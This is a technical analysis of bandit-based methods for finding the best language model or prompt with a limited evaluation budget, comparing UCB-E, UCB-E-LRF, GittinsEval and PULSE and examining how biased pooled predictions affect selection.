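UCB-E's bonus makes each candidate's estimate optimistic, but it shrinks as the candidate answers more questions. With a = 1, the bonus is 12.5 percentage points after 64 questions, 4.5 after 500 and 1 after 10,000. A candidate with a poor early result can therefore get another chance, but a clearly weak one soon stops being tested. If the leader has a well-measured accuracy of 72%, a rival at 60% stops being tested after about 70 questions, and a rival at 70% after about 2,500. When the budget runs out, UCB-E recommends the candidate with the highest average, without the bonus.

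Zhou and colleagues measure the difficulty of a selection problem by adding up 1/(gap)² over all the candidates except the best, where the gap is the distance from the best. They call this sum H₁. A rival 2 points behind adds 2,500 to it, and one 20 points behind adds only 25. They also give a guarantee for m candidates and a budget of T runs, with a suitable choice of a:

chance of finding the best ≥ 1 − 2Tm × exp(−(T − m) / (18H₁))

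The formula shows how the chance of failure falls as the budget grows, but it is too loose to use for setting a budget. Even on the easiest of the six data sets, with a budget large enough to run every candidate on every question, its upper limit on the chance of failure is far above 1. The evidence for UCB-E therefore comes from experiments. On one version of AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, UCB-E reliably found the best of 153 models after 8% of the possible runs. Methods that chose runs at random, including one that filled in the missing scores with low-rank predictions, needed 80% to 90%.

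The number of runs can be a misleading measure of spending when models differ in price. In *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, Xie, He and Cao (2026) estimated that the most expensive of 152 models on AlpacaEval cost nearly 700 times as much per question as the cheapest. Their method, GittinsEval, divides its budget according to each model's price as well as its score.

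When there are many candidates, basing the final recommendation on the highest average is also risky, because a few lucky answers may have produced that average. In tests on MMLU with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt, Xie and colleagues found that this could cause sudden large losses. GittinsEval instead starts every candidate at an assumed accuracy, updates that estimate with the real scores and subtracts one standard deviation. With its general starting assumption of 50%, a candidate with 2 right answers out of 2 scores about 0.45, and one with 160 out of 200 scores about 0.76. Most of the improvement came from the starting assumption, and the subtraction helped further in some settings.

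### How underprediction can starve the best model

Replacing UCB-E's average with a pooled estimate changes which models get tested. The bonus is designed for sampling error. For a model with about 70% accuracy, it equals about 2.2 standard errors of the plain average, so the bonus and the standard error shrink together. Prediction bias does not shrink at the same rate. If the predictions stay 4 points too low, the bonus becomes smaller than the bias once the model has answered more than 625 questions.

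This example uses models A and B again, with 10,000 questions, a = 1 and no sampling noise. UCB-E keeps their optimistic totals about equal by testing whichever model has the higher total. The table shows what happens if the predictor's bias for A never changes.

| Questions run on B | Questions run on A | Pooled estimate for A | Pooled estimate for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | about 730 | 68.3% | 70% |
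| 5,000 | about 1,150 | 68.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | about 2,500 | 69.0% | 70% |

A gets the rest of the budget only after B has no questions left. A takes the lead at 5,000 questions, after 15,000 total runs. An even split would have needed 10,000. The better model gets fewer tests because its predictions are too low, and having fewer tests lets those predictions keep their influence. With hundreds of other candidates, the budget may run out long before A gets its turn.

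Overprediction is less harmful because an overpredicted model gets tested more, and real scores then replace its inflated predictions. But these tests can still use up a lot of the budget. If a model is truly 3 points behind the best and its predictions are 6 points too high, its estimated score stays ahead until it has answered half of the benchmark.

This explanation of starvation comes from the formulas, and the published experiments did not test it separately. They measured how often each method picked the best model but did not report how many tests that model received. A predictor that learns quickly from each model's new answers would also do less damage than one with the fixed bias assumed here.

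### PULSE

Tolochinsky and colleagues combined UCB-E with corrected predictions in a method called PULSE. Like the earlier scheme, PULSE predicts each score from the ones before it, but it runs a random batch of questions at each step and multiplies every prediction by a weight λ, which it sets from past results. The correction is then the average of S − λP over the batch, multiplied by the number of unanswered questions.

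For example, suppose a model has answered 640 of 10,000 questions and got 461 right. The predictions for the other 9,360 average 0.68, and λ is 0.5. The model then gets 47 of the next 64 right, and the predictions for those 64 average 0.69. The new estimate is

(461 + 0.5 × 9,360 × 0.68 + 9,360 × (47/64 − 0.5 × 0.69)) / 10,000 = 0.729

The naive pooled estimate would be 0.683. Each step's estimate is still unbiased, because PULSE sets λ before it draws the batch.

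The ideal λ is the slope of S on P among the unanswered questions, as before. Computing it would require the missing scores, so PULSE uses a substitute:

λ = 1 − (average of P / average of P²) × c, limited to between 0 and 1

Here c is roughly the average of S − λP in the model's earlier batches. Tolochinsky and colleagues derived this rule by using the predictions in place of the unknown real scores, which in effect assumes that the two match on every question, so the rule responds to the average error but not to the correlation.

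Shuffling a predictor's scores among the questions would keep their average right but remove any information about which questions are hard. At λ = 1, the average of S − P would still be about zero, so the rule would keep λ at 1 when the best value is 0. For a model with 70% accuracy and predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, that would raise the variance by about a fifth. If informative predictions were all 4 points too low, the rule would reduce their weight, although a constant error doesn't change the ideal weight. Both mistakes waste runs but leave the estimate unbiased.

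### The test against pooling

Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on the same leaderboard records and two benchmarks as the FAQ experiment. They fixed the question traits using the older half of the models, then built sets of 1,000 models from the newer half. Each set contained the best model, a runner-up about 1, 2 or 3 points behind it, and the 998 next most accurate models.

They compared three methods:

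- UCB-E averaged the real scores and ignored the predictions.
- Naive-Pooling used the naive pooled estimate for each model.
- PULSE used the corrected estimate.

Every method ran models on batches of 64 random questions, with a total budget of 540,800 runs, about 5% of the number needed to test every model on every question. The researchers repeated each evaluation 500 times and recorded how often each method ranked the best model first.

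Naive-Pooling did worst on both benchmarks, for every gap and at every point in the budget. PULSE did best, needing up to 46% fewer runs than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. If the number of runs needed is proportional to the variance of the estimates, that saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 between predicted and real scores. This correlation is high, but it is calculated from the largest saving in the experiment.

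Naive-Pooling and UCB-E had the same selection rule, budget and random choice of questions, so the result is good evidence that using these predictions uncorrected did harm. It is weaker evidence about pooling in general, because the predictions may have been unusually out of date. Tolochinsky and colleagues report refitting the models' abilities every 1,000 steps, and each step in their printed algorithm is a batch of 64 runs. The main loop of 400,000 runs would then have 6,250 steps and only six refits. Until the first refit, each model's predictions would depend on 100 numbers fitted to its first 64 answers. Elsewhere they describe refitting after each batch, so the actual schedule is unclear. Naive-Pooling lacked the correction that would protect PULSE from out-of-date predictions.

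### The claim about narrower intervals

All three methods used the same bonus, √(1/n), so the experiment compares only their point estimates. It does not show whether PULSE's confidence intervals, which are computed from its prediction errors, are valid or useful for choosing models. A version of PULSE with a smaller bonus for well-predicted models might save more runs.

PULSE's theoretical guarantee does not help when a = 1 either, because its upper bound on the probability of failure is already at least 1.7 after counting a single step of a single model.

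Tolochinsky and colleagues also state that, apart from constants, PULSE's interval is no wider than one from the real scores alone. They base this on a lemma about variance:

variance of PULSE's estimate given the past ≤ (1 − ρ²) × variance of the plain average

The two sides measure different things. After K steps, PULSE's estimate is the average of K step estimates. Given the past, only the newest of these can vary, so the variance on the left is the newest step's variance divided by K². The variance on the right includes the randomness in all K draws. Comparing the plain average with itself in this way would also show an improvement, because after 100 questions its variance given the first 99 is only about a hundredth of its full variance.

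The claim can fail when both sides of the comparison include all the randomness, as a benchmark of three questions shows. Suppose the model gets one question right, the predictions are useless and λ is 0. After two questions, run one at a time, PULSE's estimate is 67%, 33% or 0%, depending on whether the question the model gets right was run first, second or not at all. The plain average is 50%, 50% or 0% in the same cases. Both are unbiased, but PULSE's variance is 0.074 and the plain average's is 0.056.

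PULSE does worse here because it gives every step the same weight, including early steps, when few real scores were available. On a large benchmark with useless predictions and λ = 0, its variance would be 3% higher than the plain average's after a quarter of the questions and 17% higher after half. Even after running all 10,000 questions, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.26 points for a model with 70% accuracy. A simple remedy is to use the exact accuracy once a model has answered every question.

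The lemma's proof shows that, at the ideal weight, predictions reduce the variance of each new step to 1 − ρ² times what it would be without them. As long as only a small share of the benchmark has been run, adding up the steps gives nearly the same reduction for the whole estimate. This makes PULSE's advantage in the experiment plausible, but the lemma does not prove that PULSE's interval is never wider, especially with the substitute rule for λ.

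### Uncorrected predictions that helped

Zhou and colleagues got a different result from a second method, UCB-E-LRF, where LRF stands for low-rank factorization. It uses the naive pooled estimate with no correction for bias:

1. Run a random 5% of all the pairs of candidate and question.
2. Fit 64 low-rank models to the known scores, leaving out a different random part of the scores each time. Average their predictions, and measure how much they disagree about each missing score.
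3. Add a bonus to each candidate's pooled estimate in proportion to the average disagreement over its questions, and pick the candidate with the highest total.
4. Run that candidate on the questions where the 64 models disagree most, then refit.

They compared it with UCB-E on six data sets, in order of difficulty:

| Data set | Candidates | Questions | H₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K Prompts | 205 prompts for one model | 784 | 107,445 |
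| PIQA Prompts | 177 prompts for one model | 1,546 | 66,284 |
| GSM8K Models | 122 models and settings | 1,000 | 20,562 |
| PIQA Models | 103 models and settings | 1,000 | 10,273 |
| AlpacaEval without the judge model | 153 models | 805 | 4,462 |
| AlpacaEval | 154 models | 805 | 966 |

On hard data sets such as the two sets of prompts, UCB-E-LRF needed fewer runs than UCB-E, by about 10% of all possible runs (roughly 16,000 on GSM8K Prompts). On easier ones such as AlpacaEval, it needed 2% to 3% more. Its random first stage may explain the difference, because UCB-E could find the best model on the easiest data set after just under 5% of the runs, before UCB-E-LRF had begun to choose among the candidates.

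Zhou and colleagues also tested a "score only" version that kept the pooled estimate but chose questions at random. Of their methods, this is the closest to Naive-Pooling. On GSM8K Prompts, the only hard data set in this test, the score-only version did much worse than the full method. They concluded that the measure of disagreement was crucial to the full method's advantage over UCB-E. The pooled estimate alone seems to have helped much less.

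A plausible reason for this is that running a question removes its prediction error from the pooled estimate, so it makes sense to run the questions with the largest likely errors first. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to these errors, since 64 models fitted to similar data can make the same mistake. PULSE could not simply copy the idea, because its correction needs questions chosen at random or with known probabilities.

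Xie and colleagues later got another mixed result when they modified GittinsEval so that testing one candidate also updated the estimates for similar candidates. The change helped most on MMLU subjects with few questions, but it slowed the search on PIQA and, when every run had the same cost, on GSM8K and AlpacaEval. This is only indirect evidence about pooling, because the modified method shared information about average accuracy and did not predict individual scores.

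### Why the two experiments may disagree

Tolochinsky and colleagues found that uncorrected predictions were worse than none, while Zhou and colleagues found that they could help. Their experiments differed in many ways.

| Setting | Naive-Pooling | UCB-E-LRF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 1,000 models | 103 to 205 models or prompts |
| Questions | 9,574 or 12,032 | 784 to 1,546 |
| Length of the low-rank lists | 100 | 1 |
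| Question traits | frozen, from older models | fitted to the candidates' own scores |
| Refitting | possibly only every 1,000 steps | after every batch |
| Choice of questions | random | largest disagreement |
| Share of all pairs run | up to about 5% | 5% before choosing begins, then up to 100% |
| Success | only the best model counts | near-ties with the best also count |

The number of candidates matters because a selection method is sensitive to extreme errors. If prediction biases vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 3 points, the most overpredicted of 100 models will be about 7.5 points too high, and the most overpredicted of 1,000 about 9.7. There are also more models that wrongly appear to be the best and have to be ruled out. On GSM8K Prompts, a budget of 20% leaves enough runs after the random stage to fully evaluate about 30 of the 205 prompts. The main loop for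 1,000 models on MMLU-Pro could fully evaluate only about 33. UCB-E-LRF could therefore replace predictions with real scores for a much larger share of its candidates.

A low-rank list of length 1 may also make the biases more equal. In UCB-E-LRF, the predicted score is then one number for the candidate multiplied by one number for the question. If the question numbers are 5% too low on average over the unanswered questions, candidates that should get 72% and 70% get 68.4% and 66.5%, which keeps them in the right order. A list of length 100 can describe each model in more detail, but its errors can also differ more between models. Zhou and colleagues found that length 1 worked better than 2 or 5 when every trait had to be estimated from the candidates' own scores. Length 1 may not be better when traits are fitted to thousands of older models, which provide far more data to support longer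 lists.

Zhou and colleagues justify length 1 partly by noting that the second component of each score table is small compared with the first. For GSM8K Prompts, it is 16% as large. This is weak evidence that the missing scores are predictable, because the first component mostly reflects the overall average. A table of the same size filled at random, with each answer having an independent 30% chance of being right, would give about the same figure.

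Frozen traits are a likely source of unequal bias, because they can be out of date for one new model and still about right for another. Traits fitted to the candidates can adapt. In the hardest data sets in the work by Zhou and colleagues, the candidates were also different prompts for a single model, which are more likely to share prediction errors.

The definition of success probably explains less, but it favours UCB-E-LRF. In some of the tests, a candidate within 1 point of the best counted as correct, so small differences in bias among the leading prompts did not matter. Tolochinsky and colleagues kept every other model at least about 1 point below the best and counted only the best as correct.

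Of these differences, the choice of questions has the most direct support, which comes from the score-only test on one data set. The others are plausible, but neither experiment varied the number of candidates or compared frozen traits with freshly fitted ones.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would run UCB-E and four uncorrected methods on the same sets of 1,000 models. The four methods would cover each combination of frozen or freshly fitted traits and random or disagreement-driven questions. All of them would need the same bonus, refitting schedule, list length and definition of success. If pooling failed with frozen traits but not with fresh ones, however the questions were chosen, the traits would be the main problem. If pooling failed only with random questions, whichever traits were used, the choice of questions would explain most of the disagreement.

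Repeating the comparison on random subsets of 100 models from each set would show how much the number of candidates matters. The researchers could then vary the length of the low-rank lists from 1 to 100. They should include PULSE with random questions to show how much a correction adds in each case. They should also include a paired method such as SySRs, which might achieve the same saving without predictions.

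Xie and colleagues compared recommendation rules by replaying the same sequence of runs under each rule, and researchers could test for starvation in a similar way. They would record the runs that plain UCB-E chose, then compute the naive pooled estimates from those runs. If the best model ranked first in these estimates much more often than it did when Naive-Pooling chose its own runs, poor allocation of tests would be responsible for much of the damage. If it ranked first just as rarely, the bias in the final estimates would be enough to explain the damage. Recording how many tests the best model received, and how its prediction bias changed over time, would show whether underprediction caused the starvation.

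The full score tables already exist, so none of this requires new model runs. Tolochinsky and colleagues report that one run of PULSE on the full budget takes about a minute. Fitting 64 low-rank models after every batch would take much longer on 1,000 candidates, so the researchers might have to refit less often, using the same schedule for every method.
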